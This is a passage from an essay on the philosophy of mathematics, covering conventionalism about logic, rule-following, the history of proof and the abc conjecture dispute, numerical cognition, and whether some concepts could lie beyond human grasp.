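4. If (1) and (2) are both true, then (3) is true.

Since (1) and (2) are both true, we conclude that (3) is. But this step goes from a conditional and its first half to its second half, which is the kind of step R was supposed to permit. If we needed R for the original step, we need it again for this one. Applying R again gives us a longer conditional, and using that conditional takes another step of the same kind. We also needed logic to get from "whenever" in R to the particular case in (4). So people have to be able to reason before they can use a stated convention, and logic can't have come from stated conventions.

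Quine considered the reply that people follow conventions before anyone states them, as they speak grammatically before anyone writes a grammar. He admitted that this fits what we do. But he doubted that following an unstated convention of logic differs from simply holding on to logic more firmly than to anything else, and if it doesn't, calling logic a convention would explain nothing.

### Warren's unstated rules

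Warren's *Logical Conventionalism* defends the view that Quine thought was empty. His conventions are rules of inference that people follow when they use words such as "and", "not" and "if". In *Warren's Conventionalism*, Sider compares them to rules of grammar and describes our conforming to them as a complex fact about our dispositions. Someone with the right dispositions infers (3) from (1) and (2) without consulting R, so the regress never starts.

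Warren holds that these rules also give the words their meaning. To mean "and" by a word is to infer "A and B" from A together with B, and to infer A and B separately from "A and B". On his view, there is then no further question whether the rules preserve truth. We also don't need evidence before using them, because speaking a language, like riding a bike, isn't a claim that needs support.

This seems to answer the regress objection. Quine's other complaint is harder to assess, but Warren thinks any reasonable account of rule-following will distinguish following a rule from firmly believing something. Topey's *Linguistic Convention and Worldly Fact* adds that Quine's worry would also apply to theories of meaning unrelated to conventionalism.

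Dummett raised a version of the problem that applies to unstated rules too. From the rules for "and", we can derive that "A and B" implies "B and A". Nobody adopted this as a separate convention, so it seems to hold because of a logical connection between conventions, which isn't itself a convention. Warren replies that people who follow the basic rules are already following the derived ones indirectly.

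In *An Argument from Proof Theory against Implicit Conventionalism*, Golan objects that conventionalists haven't explained what to say about rules that are admissible but not derivable. A rule is admissible if adding it would never let us prove anything new. Suppose our only rules for "number" are that 0 is a number, and that if n is a number, so is n + 1. The rule "if n + 1 is a number, so is n" is admissible, since it adds nothing to the list 0, 1, 2 and so on. But it isn't derivable, because no chain of steps using the first two rules leads from its premise to its conclusion. It is unclear whether people who follow the first two rules are also following the third.

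A different problem arises if rules alone give logical words their meaning. The logician Arthur Prior invented the word "tonk" and gave it two rules: from A, infer "A tonk B", and from "A tonk B", infer B. Anyone who adopts both can prove any sentence from any other. Most philosophers who think that rules give logical words their meaning therefore restrict which rules can do so. Warren doesn't, so he has to accept that every sentence would be true in a language with "tonk", although the sentences would no longer mean what they mean to us.

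Something similar happened to Gottlob Frege. In 1893 he published a system that included rules for sets, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that it led to a contradiction, from which every statement follows. Frege had not chosen this result when he chose the rules. No one had control over it, even if Russell was only applying the rules further, as Warren can say.

Because of Gödel's first theorem, a conventionalist must also either say that some arithmetical statements are neither true nor false or find rules that no machine could check. Warren has argued elsewhere that people can, and perhaps do, follow a rule with infinitely many premises: if 0 has a property, and 1 has it, and 2 has it, and so on, infer that every number has it. That rule would settle all of arithmetic, but it is doubtful that anyone with a finite life has ever followed it.

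### Wittgenstein on following a rule

Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what makes one way of applying a rule to a new case the right way. He imagined a teacher who trains a pupil to write the series 2, 4, 6, 8 and tests him on numbers below 1,000. When the pupil goes further, he writes 1,000, 1,004, 1,008, 1,012 and insists he is going on in the same way. Everything the teacher has shown him fits the rule "add 2 up to 1,000, and 4 after that". The teacher can explain further, but the pupil could misunderstand that explanation too.

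Wittgenstein didn't think the pupil was right. He thought "add 2" has a correct use because people share a practice, in which they are trained and largely agree about what to do next. He also thought that when people accept a proof, they accept a new rule about what to count as correct, not a description of a mathematical reality.

Wright (2025), in *Reflections on Wittgenstein on the Normativity of Arithmetic*, gives an example that makes this more plausible. Suppose you count seven bananas and five apples in a bowl with no other fruit, then count all the fruit and get thirteen. However often this happened, you would conclude that you had miscounted, that someone had added a piece, or perhaps that you were going mad, but not that 7 + 5 is sometimes 13. People treated Euclid's geometry in much the same way until measurements of light showed that it doesn't hold everywhere in space. Arithmetic,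 which Wittgenstein called part of a "network of norms", seems immune to such evidence. Wright finds it puzzling how counting on our fingers as children could entitle us to so much confidence, and he doesn't answer that challenge.

But we may treat 7 + 5 = 12 as a rule because we think it is true. A community that adopted 7 + 5 = 13 instead would expect 13 pieces of fruit after adding 5 to 7, but would count only 12.

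Dummett took Wittgenstein to mean that we are free to accept or reject each step of a proof, so that every theorem is a new decision. Scholars dispute this reading. If we do have this freedom, it is hard to see why Frege couldn't have decided that Russell's contradiction didn't follow from his axioms.

### What happened to Euler's formula

The second claim, about what passes as a proof, has better historical evidence. Imre Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations*, first published as a series of articles in 1963 and 1964, retells the history of one theorem as a classroom discussion. In 1750 Leonhard Euler noticed that if a solid with flat faces has V corners, E edges and F faces, then V − E + F = 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

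Augustin-Louis Cauchy published a proof in 1813. Suppose the solid is hollow and made of rubber. We remove one face and stretch the rest out flat. This leaves one face fewer, so we need to show that V − E + F = 1 for the flat network. We draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total doesn't change. We then remove the triangles one at a time from the outside. Each removal takes away either an edge and a face, or two edges, a corner and a face, so again the total doesn't change. One triangle remains, and 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

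Mathematicians then found solids for which the formula fails.

| Solid | V | E | F | V − E + F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 |
| Picture frame with mitred corners | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 |
| Two tetrahedra joined along an edge | 6 | 11 | 8 | 3 |

Some people refused to call these solids polyhedra and tightened the definition to exclude them, which Lakatos called monster-barring. Others restricted the theorem to convex solids, which have no dents or holes. That was safe, but it left out many solids for which the formula works. Lakatos preferred to find the step in the proof that the counterexample breaks and make it a condition of the theorem. The picture frame breaks the first step, because you can't stretch a frame flat after removing only one face. Later mathematicians found a more general formula, V − E + F = 2 −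 2g, where g is the number of holes through the solid. It gives the correct answer, 0, for the frame.

So mathematicians don't always deduce theorems from fixed definitions. Here they chose the definition of "polyhedron" partly to suit the proof. But they didn't choose the numbers in the last column. The frame gives 0 whether or not we call it a polyhedron, so they had to change something.

### Proof as a social process

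In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians rarely believe a theorem because someone has derived it from axioms. They believe it because colleagues have read the proof, explained it to each other, simplified it and used it in their own work, which would probably have exposed any important mistake. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were criticising plans to prove that computer programs were correct. They thought such proofs were so long and dull that nobody would ever read them this way.

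One of their examples concerned two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who announced contradictory results. The groups exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's. A third group then proved the American result in a different way, and the Japanese group went back to reconsider. Both groups had known from the start that at least one of their proofs was wrong. The third proof mattered because it was evidence about which one, not because it made the vote two to one.

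The mathematician Reuben Hersh went further than De Millo and his colleagues. He thought numbers themselves are social things, like money or laws, and that in practice a proof is an argument that convinces qualified judges.

William Thurston, a leading twentieth-century geometer, believed that mathematical knowledge exists mainly in the minds of a community, and that experts check results mostly by thinking about the ideas, not by checking formal steps. In a 1994 essay, "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics", he described how an expert can explain an idea to a colleague in the same field in a few minutes, when a lecture on it would take an hour and the written paper might take days to read. Early in his career he proved many theorems about structures called foliations, and other people soon left the field, partly, he thought, because his papers relied on ways of thinking that readers didn't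 share. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into teaching people how he thought. His account of how people come to know a theorem is compatible with any view of what makes the theorem true.

In the Quanta Magazine interview *Why Mathematical Proof Is a Social Compact*, the number theorist Andrew Granville says the main point of a proof is to persuade the reader. He thinks the best check we have is for many people to look at the proof from different perspectives. Even then, in his view, we only hope that it is correct, and we can't step outside our own period to see which assumptions we are making.

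He gives calculus as an example. To find the slope of the curve y = x², seventeenth-century mathematicians took two points on the curve, at x and x + o, where o is a tiny quantity. The slope between these points is ((x + o)² − x²)/o, which simplifies to 2x + o, and they then dropped the o to get 2x. This was inconsistent, because they had to assume o wasn't zero to divide by it and then assume it was zero to drop it. Nineteenth-century mathematicians instead said that we can bring 2x + o as close as we like to 2x by making o small enough.

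A journal would now reject the older argument, but the slope is still 2x. Some other results of the time turned out to need extra conditions. What counts as a proof has changed and could change again, but mathematicians had reasons for preferring the new standards.

### The dispute over the abc conjecture

Granville's example of this compact breaking down is Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, which concerns whole numbers with a + b = c and no common factor. In 3 + 125 = 128, for example, the primes that divide the three numbers are 2, 3 and 5, and the product of these primes is 30, much less than 128. According to the conjecture, such cases are rare. For any fixed power greater than 1, c exceeds the product raised to that power for only finitely many choices of a and b.

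Mochizuki released his proof of the abc conjecture in August 2012. It ran to more than 500 pages and relied on his own new theory, inter-universal Teichmüller theory, which almost nobody else could follow. That November, in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*, the mathematician O'Neil (2012) wrote that the work wasn't yet a proof, because an author is responsible for convincing other mathematicians.

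In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix visited Kyoto to discuss the proof with Mochizuki. They concluded that the argument for a result called Corollary 3.12 had what one of them called a "serious, unfixable gap". Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood the theory. The papers appeared in 2021 in a journal that his institute runs. He was its chief editor, though other editors handled the papers. Peter Woit wrote in a blog post that year, *ABC is Still a Conjecture*, that most mathematicians had moved on and that only a small circle in Kyoto and Nottingham still defended the proof.

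Joshi (2025) takes a third position in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, arguing that the proof is incomplete because Mochizuki never properly showed that there are many different structures of the kind it compares. But Joshi thinks Scholze and Stix were wrong to conclude that there can't be many different structures of this kind.

Mochizuki (2025), in *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)*, rejects both criticisms. He points out that his papers passed peer review, and that Scholze and Stix never published their manuscript or proved that their simplified version of the theory was equivalent to his. He complains that mathematical validity is becoming a matter of "faith en masse". He and O'Neil both appeal to the burden of proof, but disagree about who bears it.

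Mochizuki and Project LANA, a group of outsiders at ZEN University in Japan, both now hope to use Lean. Mochizuki (2026), in *On the Formalization of IUT*, describes it as a way to communicate his argument independently of "human social/political structures", though his code was still a skeleton in April. ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) describes the interim report that the project presented on July 17. Many members couldn't see how Corollary 3.12 follows from Theorem 3.11, partly because the IUT papers don't clearly explain why two calculations are supposed to be "tautologically equivalent". The project is still suspending judgment because the proof may have a real gap or its members may not understand the theory well enough.

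Woit (2026), in *Various and Sundry*, concluded that LANA had found a gap exactly where Scholze and Stix had said there was one, and that the journal's referees had failed. A reader replied with passages from the LANA report, whose account of what is wrong differs from Scholze and Stix's. LANA's members accept that the comparison in the 2018 manuscript doesn't work, but they think Mochizuki intended a different one, which isn't obviously false but which they can't prove. Woit, who says he isn't an expert, didn't think this changed much.

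Mochizuki's argument has so far failed to convince most mathematicians outside his circle in Kyoto, and O'Neil and Granville are right that this matters. But everyone in the dispute treats it as a factual question whether Corollary 3.12 follows from Theorem 3.11. If a proof were simply whatever a community accepts, neither side would be mistaken, because the argument would be a proof for Mochizuki's circle and not for most mathematicians elsewhere.

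### Agreement, mistakes and checking

The philosopher Jody Azzouni has argued that a dispute like this is very unusual in mathematics, and that this sets mathematics apart from other social practices. Religions split, and laws and table manners diverge when communities lose touch. Mathematicians in different cultures keep getting the same answers, although nobody forces them to. For example, Mādhava or his followers in Kerala found that π/4 = 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + … well before Gottfried Leibniz found it in Europe in the 1670s. Azzouni explains this agreement by arguing that an informal proof indicates a formal derivation that one could check mechanically.

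This is a good argument against treating theorems as customs, but it doesn't support realism. Azzouni himself doesn't believe that numbers exist. The agreement also doesn't extend to all the starting points, since Brouwer and Hilbert never agreed about the law of excluded middle.

Mathematicians also reject a proof once they find a mistake in it, however many people have accepted it. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Other mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a case that the argument didn't cover. They then agreed that it had never been a proof. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), three of them have since been retracted because of a sign error.

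Mathematicians sometimes say that an argument they all accepted is invalid, so acceptance can't be what makes an argument valid. They may still miss some mistakes, and if everyone overlooked the same one, they would be as confident in the result as they are in real theorems. This is Granville's point that we can't step outside our own time.

Formal proof is supposed to help settle disputes over proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists difficult results that now have formal proofs, such as Fermat's Last Theorem. Anyone can run the check, whichever side they are on. Granville doubts that formal proof is much more secure than other mathematics, because people still have to translate the theorem into Lean. That is a reason to check the translation, but whether the proof passes Lean's check is still not a matter of opinion.

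One could still ask, as with Wittgenstein's pupil, why one way of applying even these rules is correct and another isn't. Perhaps that ultimately depends on people reacting to their training in similar ways. But reading a thermometer depends on this too, and we don't conclude that temperature is a convention.

The rules of proof are conventional to some extent. Lean's designers could have left out the law of excluded middle, and no check could show that mathematicians who prefer to work without it are making a mistake. But once mathematicians have chosen their rules and definitions, they can't also decide whether Corollary 3.12 follows from Theorem 3.11.

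## What in mathematics comes from the make-up of the human brain?

People chose whether Lean should include the law of excluded middle, but they didn't choose all their mathematical starting points. Babies, for example, have some sense of quantity before anyone teaches them. The evidence supports the claim that the brain has a large influence on which mathematics people do, how they write it and which proofs they like. Even if arithmetic grew out of abilities like a baby's sense of quantity, this evidence doesn't show that the brain makes any mathematics true, or that a creature with a different brain could have a different arithmetic.

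### Quantity without counting

Most people can see at a glance that there are three cups on a table. This ability, called subitizing, works only for up to three or four objects. For larger collections, people have an approximate sense of number that follows Weber's law, which means that how easily they can tell two quantities apart depends on the ratio between them. Telling 10 dots from 20 is about as easy as telling 40 from 80, and much easier than telling 70 from 80. According to Izard (2008), researchers have found this pattern in infants from four and a half months, in Western adults, and in remote peoples whose languages have few number words.

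Those peoples are useful to study because nearly everyone else grows up surrounded by numerals. In *Exact and Approximate Arithmetic in an Amazonian Indigene Group*, Pica, Lemer and colleagues (2004) tested 55 speakers of Mundurukú, a Brazilian language with number words only up to five, and ten French speakers for comparison. Even the Mundurukú number words are inexact. Speakers who saw five dots used the word for five, which means roughly "a handful", only 28% of the time, and they also used it for six, seven, eight or nine dots.

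The participants then saw pairs of sets, each with 20 to 80 dots, and pointed to the larger. The youngest Mundurukú children, who were under five on average, did worst but were still right 70.5% of the time. The Weber fraction, which measures how imprecise people's estimates are relative to the size of the number, was 0.17 for the Mundurukú and 0.12 for the French. In another task, participants watched two sets of dots go into a can and compared the total with a third set. Every Mundurukú group was right at least 80.7% of the time, and the Mundurukú were as precise as the French.

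The Mundurukú found exact subtraction much harder. Participants saw up to eight dots, some of which then disappeared, and had to say whether none, one or two remained. The Mundurukú could name all of these answers, but their performance fell quickly as the starting number grew, while that of the French fell only slightly. Pica and colleagues concluded that exact arithmetic beyond four or five depends on a counting system based on language. They also mention a few patients with impaired language who could still calculate exactly, so the connection may be less simple in people who have already learned to count.

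The Pirahã, another Amazonian people, may have no exact number words. In *Number as a cognitive technology*, Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008) showed speakers one spool of thread and then added more, one at a time. The speakers used different words for one spool and two, as earlier researchers had reported. But when the researchers started with ten spools and took them away, all four participants were using the supposed word for "one" by the time three spools were left, and one of them used it for six. The word seems to mean something closer to "few".

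Fourteen speakers then tried to match sets of up to ten objects. They were nearly always right when they could see the experimenter's spools and put a balloon next to each. They made more mistakes when the experimenter hid the spools, or dropped them one by one into a container. Frank, quoted in Science News' *Numbers beyond words*, concluded that number words are "a cognitive technology" for keeping track of exact quantities over time, and don't change people's underlying representation of number.

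Cognition and Culture's *The debate over maths in the Amazon* reported that Stanislas Dehaene, who worked on the Mundurukú study, didn't believe this, and that the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke pointed to possible experimental biases. Caleb Everett and Keren Madora later repeated the easiest matching task in a different Pirahã village, and found that people made mistakes with quantities above three even when they could see all the objects. They suggested that people in the first village had done better because Madora had taught them some invented number words. *Linguistic Relativity and Numeric Cognition*, which reviews three studies of the Pirahã, concludes that language helps people recognise exact quantities above three. The samples are small, and it is still unclear whether number words create the idea of an exact large number or only help people keep it in mind.

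The number line also seems to be partly a product of schooling. In *Log or linear?*, Dehaene, Izard and colleagues (2008) gave people a line with one dot at the left end and ten at the right, and asked them where other quantities belonged. The Mundurukú spaced the quantities logarithmically, so that equal ratios took up equal distances. The halfway point between 1 and 10 on such a line is √10, or about 3.2, rather than 5.5 as on a ruler. Western adults spaced written numerals evenly, but they also spaced sets of dots logarithmically when they couldn't easily count them.

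### Fitting long arguments into a small memory

People can keep only a few things in mind at once. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put the limit at about seven items, and in 2001 Nelson Cowan argued that it is closer to four. But a single item can contain a lot of information. The digits 149162536 are hard to remember one by one, but easy for someone who notices that they are the first six squares written in a row.

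Definitions do the same for mathematics. A number p is prime if p > 1 and, whenever p = a × b, either a or b is 1. With this definition, we can state the twin prime conjecture as "for every n there is a p greater than n such that p and p + 2 are both prime." Without it, we would have to write out the condition about a and b twice. If each new definition used the previous one twice, the written-out version would double in length each time. After a hundred such steps it would contain about 10³⁰ copies of the original, but each new definition would still fit on a line. Lemmas, which are small theorems that mathematicians use to prove larger ones, shorten proofs in the same way.

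Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression is all you need*, trace the idea back to place notation for numbers. With symbols for one, ten, a hundred and so on up to a hundred thousand, we can write any number below a million using at most 54 symbols, instead of up to 999,999 tally marks. They also measured hundreds of thousands of definitions and theorems in Lean's mathematical library. An entry's written length stayed about the same however many layers of definitions lay beneath it. But when every definition and lemma was written out in full, the length roughly doubled with each layer, and the longest entry reached about 10¹⁰⁴ symbols.

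That figure is a little misleading because it counts a lemma again every time a proof uses it, while a person or a computer would need to check each lemma only once. People also wrote the library to be readable, so its short entries aren't surprising. Still, the figure shows how much people with small memories can do by naming things.

Aksenov and colleagues also argue that most of formal mathematics doesn't compress like this. In their simplest model, a proof is a string of symbols. If the order of the symbols matters and there are no other rules, there are so many long strings that even a fairly large stock of abbreviations can't shorten all of them by more than a constant factor. They infer that the mathematics people discover and value is a small part of formal mathematics, where nested definitions compress unusually well.

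### Are numbers metaphors?

The linguist George Lakoff and the psychologist Rafael Núñez went much further in *Where Mathematics Comes From* (2000), arguing that people understand abstract mathematics through metaphors from bodily experience. For arithmetic, these are collecting objects, building things out of parts, measuring with a stick and moving along a path. Adding can be understood as putting two piles together, or as taking more steps in the same direction. They argued that we get the idea of infinity by imagining that an endless process has a final result, as a walk does. They concluded that the only mathematics we can know is a product of human brains and bodies, and that belief in any other kind is a matter of faith.

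Many mathematicians were sympathetic to the idea that metaphors help people learn, but thought the book missed much of what they do. James Madden, who reviewed it for the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*, found its picture of mathematical thinking disappointingly pale. Another objection is that one person can think of the same thing in several ways. Thurston's 1994 essay, for example, lists many ways to think of a derivative, including as a slope and as a speed. If people can switch between these and still be talking about derivatives, the meaning of the word can't be any single metaphor.

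Metaphors can also lead to wrong answers. If adding is putting piles together, a total can never be smaller than one of its parts, which is false for negative numbers. Walking backwards along a path helps with adding negative numbers, but it is less clear what it tells us about (−4) × (−4). Pantsar (2021), in *Objectivity in Mathematics, Without Mathematical Objects*, calls it a convention that the answer is 16, although he accepts that there are good algebraic reasons for it. Suppose we want a × (b + c) = a × b + a × c to hold for negative numbers too. Then

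0 = (−4) × (4 + (−4)) = −16 + (−4) × (−4),

so the answer has to be 16. We could give up the rule, but we can't keep it and choose a different answer.

Frege had already given the main philosophical reply in 1884. If the number two were an idea in someone's mind, he wrote, there would be my two, your two, and perhaps millions of others. He also distinguished how people come to believe something from whether it is true. 7 × 8 is 56 even if a child learns it out of fear of a teacher. Lakoff and Núñez can draw a conclusion about mathematical truth from facts about how we understand mathematics only if they assume that mathematical truth consists in human understanding, which realists deny. Jerzykiewicz (2009), in *A Cognitive Approach to Benacerraf's Dilemma*, even argues that cognitive scientists should be realists about mathematics.

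### Objectivity without mathematical objects

Pantsar gives biology a more limited role. He calls subitizing and estimation "proto-arithmetical" because he thinks they fall short of arithmetic. In 1992 the psychologist Karen Wynn showed infants two dolls going behind a screen one after the other. The infants looked longer if only one doll was there when the screen was removed, and Wynn concluded that they could add. Pantsar replies that the infants may just have been keeping track of how many dolls there should be.

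On his account, cultures built arithmetic on these abilities over many generations, and children who learn it reuse older brain circuits. Educated adults still show traces of this reuse. They take longer to decide whether two numerals are the same when comparing 71 with 65 than when comparing 79 with 65, although they could tell from the shapes alone.

Because nearly everyone has these abilities, Pantsar calls arithmetic "maximally intersubjective". He thinks this could explain why arithmetic seems objective, without assuming that numbers exist independently of us. The shared abilities could also explain why arithmetic is so useful in science. Either they evolved to detect how the world divides into objects, or they reflect a structure that our minds impose on everything we observe, including what scientists observe. He leaves both possibilities open and accepts that numbers might still exist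 independently of us.

This is a good explanation of why nobody disputes 1 + 1 = 2, but it works less well for 71 + 65 = 136, because neither subitizing nor estimation can distinguish 136 objects from 137. Pantsar points out that the Maya, the Chinese and the Greeks developed arithmetic independently and agreed about addition and multiplication. Their shared biology may explain why they all started counting, but their agreement about large numbers seems to be a consequence of counting itself.

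### Did evolution give us true beliefs about numbers?

If our sense of number is a product of evolution, one might worry that it evolved to be useful and not to be accurate. The argument goes like this:

1. Natural selection shaped our basic beliefs about numbers.
2. Selection favours beliefs that help people survive and have children, whether or not they are true.
3. So we would have had the same beliefs about numbers even if they had been false.
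4. If we would have believed something whether or not it was true, we have no good reason to trust it.

We would then have no good reason to trust our basic beliefs about numbers. This is Benacerraf's challenge, with evolution added to explain why we would hold those beliefs whether or not they were true.

Pantsar would reject the first premise as it stands, because he thinks natural selection gave us only proto-arithmetical abilities. But someone could restate the argument for very small sums, which these abilities seem to support.

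The third premise is harder to assess. The philosopher Richard Joyce replied to it that he thought we couldn't explain why it was useful to believe that 1 + 1 = 2 without assuming that it is true. For example, if three lions are chasing you and two give up, it would be a bad mistake to think you were safe.

Clarke-Doane disputed this in a 2012 paper, "Morality and Mathematics". Suppose one lion is hiding behind bush A and another behind bush B. Someone who believes that 1 + 1 = 2 stays away, while someone who believes that 1 + 1 = 0 walks over and gets eaten. We can explain this without mentioning numbers:

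- There is a lion x behind A, and no other lion is there.
- There is a lion y behind B, and no other lion is there.
- x and y are different lions.
- So x and y are both behind the bushes, and no other lions are.

This is a logical truth about lions. Clarke-Doane asks us to imagine that 1 + 1 = 0 were true of the realist's numbers. The same lions would have been behind the bushes, and the person who believed that 1 + 1 = 2 would still have survived. So selection may explain why our beliefs fit the facts about lions, but not why they fit the facts about numbers.

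Whether this works depends on whether we can separate facts about arithmetic from facts about things like lions. The philosopher Agustín Rayo, whose view Pantsar discusses, holds that for the number of dinosaurs to be zero *just is* for there to be no dinosaurs. If so, for the number of lions to be two just is for there to be a lion x, a different lion y, and no other lions. Then the arithmetic couldn't change while the lions stayed the same, and ancestors who were right about lions were also right about small numbers. Realists who think numbers are objects separate from lions can't give this answer so easily.

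Clarke-Doane doesn't conclude that we should stop believing that 1 + 1 = 2. If evolution was bound to give us this belief, and the belief couldn't have been false, then evolution makes it safer in the sense he thinks matters for Benacerraf's challenge. This argument doesn't help with the continuum hypothesis, because no one's survival depended on the sizes of infinite sets.

### A jellyfish with nothing to count

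The mathematician Michael Atiyah doubted that every intelligent being would develop even the whole numbers. In a 1995 book review, he imagined an intelligent jellyfish, vast and solitary, living deep in the Pacific. It would feel motion, temperature and pressure but never encounter separate objects. Atiyah thought it would have nothing to count, so it would not form the idea of a whole number.

One answer is that the jellyfish could count its own pulses. Atiyah could reply that its movements and sensations might be continuous too. Some mathematics is certainly possible without whole numbers. Alfred Tarski proved that if we can talk only about adding, multiplying and comparing real numbers, we can't define which of them are whole numbers. He also found a mechanical procedure that settles every question in this language, so Gödel's incompleteness theorem doesn't apply to it. A jellyfish could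 do a lot of geometry in this language.

But the jellyfish would probably come across whole numbers once it began to study waves, even if it had never met two of anything. The curve sin(πx) crosses zero exactly when x is a whole number, so anyone who has the sine function and π can define the whole numbers and then ask about twin primes.

A second answer is that arithmetic can be true of things that don't understand it. Martin Gardner, who wrote about mathematics for a general audience, argued that if two dinosaurs joined two others in a clearing, there were four dinosaurs there, even though no people existed and the dinosaurs couldn't count. Pantsar discusses a related case, cicadas that spend 13 or 17 years underground before they emerge. The proposed explanation is that prime-numbered cycles reduce how often the cicadas coincide with other insects that have long life cycles. An insect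 with a four-year cycle could coincide with every emergence of a 12-year cicada, but with a 13-year cicada only once every 52 years. The cicadas clearly don't have to understand prime numbers for this explanation to work, though philosophers disagree about whether it really needs prime numbers at all.

The jellyfish example is therefore a good reason to doubt that all intelligent beings would develop the same concepts, but it doesn't show that the truth of 2 + 2 = 4 depends on anyone having the concept of a number.

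### Which mathematics people do

Brains may determine which truths people study, even if they don't determine what is true. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, imagine a network of every statement that can be proved from some set of axioms, with links from premises to conclusions. Almost all of these statements are worthless. For example, joining every pair of ten theorems with "and" gives roughly 100 new ones. Doing the same with those gives 10,000, and after ten rounds there are about 10¹⁰²⁴. They call human mathematics a small "ribbon" within this network, and ask what determines which statements belong to it.

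Important theorems may stand out because of the structure of the network itself. For example, a theorem might be important if it is short to state but its shortest proof is very long, since quoting it saves a lot of work. Or the ribbon may reflect human interests, including our need to deal with a three-dimensional world. Barkeshli and colleagues suspect that both matter, and compare the history of mathematics to the history of life, which natural laws constrain but chance events also shape. They suggest a thought experiment in which two groups of mathematicians can ask an oracle anything but can't talk to each other. We don't know whether the two groups would end up with similar mathematics.

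Some features of the ribbon may have little to do with humans in particular. Barkeshli and colleagues point out that even AI systems a billion times faster than us couldn't handle proofs with 10¹⁰⁰ steps, so they would also need to look for mathematics that definitions can compress. Any finite mind would have this problem, although a mind with a larger memory might need less compression than we do.

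In *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*, the number theorist Akshay Venkatesh gives an example where human psychology seems to matter more. The problem was to find all positive whole numbers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a is the same for every large enough n. The only answer is a = b = 1. Venkatesh began, as his training had taught him, by working modulo a prime p, which means keeping only remainders after division by p. AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, started with remainders after division by ab + 1, which is usually not prime. This in effect handles all the prime factors of ab + 1 at once, rather than one prime at a time as Venkatesh did.

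He prefers primes because most of school algebra still works with them. Modulo 7, you can undo multiplication by 3 by multiplying by 5, since 3 × 5 = 15 leaves remainder 1. Modulo 6, you can't undo it, because 3 × 2 and 3 × 4 both leave remainder 0. Venkatesh thinks arithmetic modulo a prime stands out to us because it suits human psychology. This may explain why number theorists use it so often, but the difference between arithmetic modulo 7 and modulo 6 is a mathematical fact that would hold for AlphaProof too.

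Venkatesh likes Philip Davis and Reuben Hersh's definition of mathematics as the study of "mental objects with reproducible properties". A story changes as people retell it, but someone who learns what a right angle is will either remember it correctly or forget it. This definition makes mathematics a human activity, but it doesn't explain why mathematical objects are so much more reproducible than other mental objects.

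Mathematicians have also rewritten their subject many times, and a change of language can make some results easier to find and others harder. Heinrich Weber's 1908 textbook used three functions where modern number theorists mostly use one, called *j*. The modern choice is more elegant, but Weber calculated by hand, and his functions gave much simpler numbers. In one case he needed the equation x³ − 2x² + 2x − 2 = 0, while the corresponding equation for *j* has a coefficient with fifteen digits.

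In 1952 Kurt Heegner, a schoolteacher, used Weber's functions to solve a problem of Gauss's about which number systems of a certain kind allow each number to be factorised into primes in only one way. Mathematicians disregarded his proof until after his death. Venkatesh thinks this was partly because Weber's work contained imprecisions and Heegner was an outsider, and perhaps also because Weber's style had gone out of fashion. Mathematicians went back to Heegner's argument only after others had proved the result in different ways, and they found that it was essentially valid.

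## Could there be concepts that no human can grasp?

Mathematicians disregarded Heegner's proof for years, but they could follow it once they went back to it. A much stronger mind might use concepts that no human could learn, however good the teacher. Several philosophers think there are such concepts, and they argue roughly as follows:

1. Every finite mind has a particular make-up, which limits the concepts it can form.
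2. Other animals can't form some concepts that we have, such as the concept of a prime number.
3. Human brains evolved as other animals' brains did, and nothing exempts them from having limits.
4. So there are probably concepts that we can't form but that some other mind could.

### From rats to superintelligence

In *The Modularity of Mind*, the philosopher Fodor (1983) used the term "epistemic boundedness" for the idea that built-in constraints limit which problems people can solve, and so what they can know. He thought every finite mind had such constraints, whether or not it evolved, because its structure determines which thoughts it can have. If he was right, a superintelligence would also be unable to form some concepts.

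The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which will always elude us. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis report in *The end of science?* (2020) that he considers it a truism, for anyone who accepts modern biology, that human cognition has limits.

McGinn's *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989) introduced the idea of cognitive closure. A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts could never allow it to grasp that property or theory. A monkey may be able to grasp something that a rat can't, and a human something that a monkey can't. McGinn stresses that a property is no less real because some minds are closed to it. Electrons exist, although monkeys presumably can't conceive of them.

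Colin McGinn describes an imaginary mind whose ideas are all copies of things it has perceived, as David Hume thought ours were. Such a mind could never form the concept of an atom. It could notice that ice melts, for example, and wonder why, but it could never find out. The world would always be mysterious to it, but only because of its own limits. McGinn thinks we are in this position with consciousness. He is sure that some natural property of the brain explains it, but argues that neither introspection nor the study of the brain could give us the concept of that property.

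Rats and monkeys don't have language, so they may not tell us much about ourselves. Thomas Nagel used a closer comparison in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). As Edward explains in *Nagel on Conceivability* (2009), Nagel considers people who have a mental age of nine all their lives. They can talk and reason, but they can't understand some truths that other people can. Nagel then imagines beings as far above us as we are above these people, who might understand truths that we can't.

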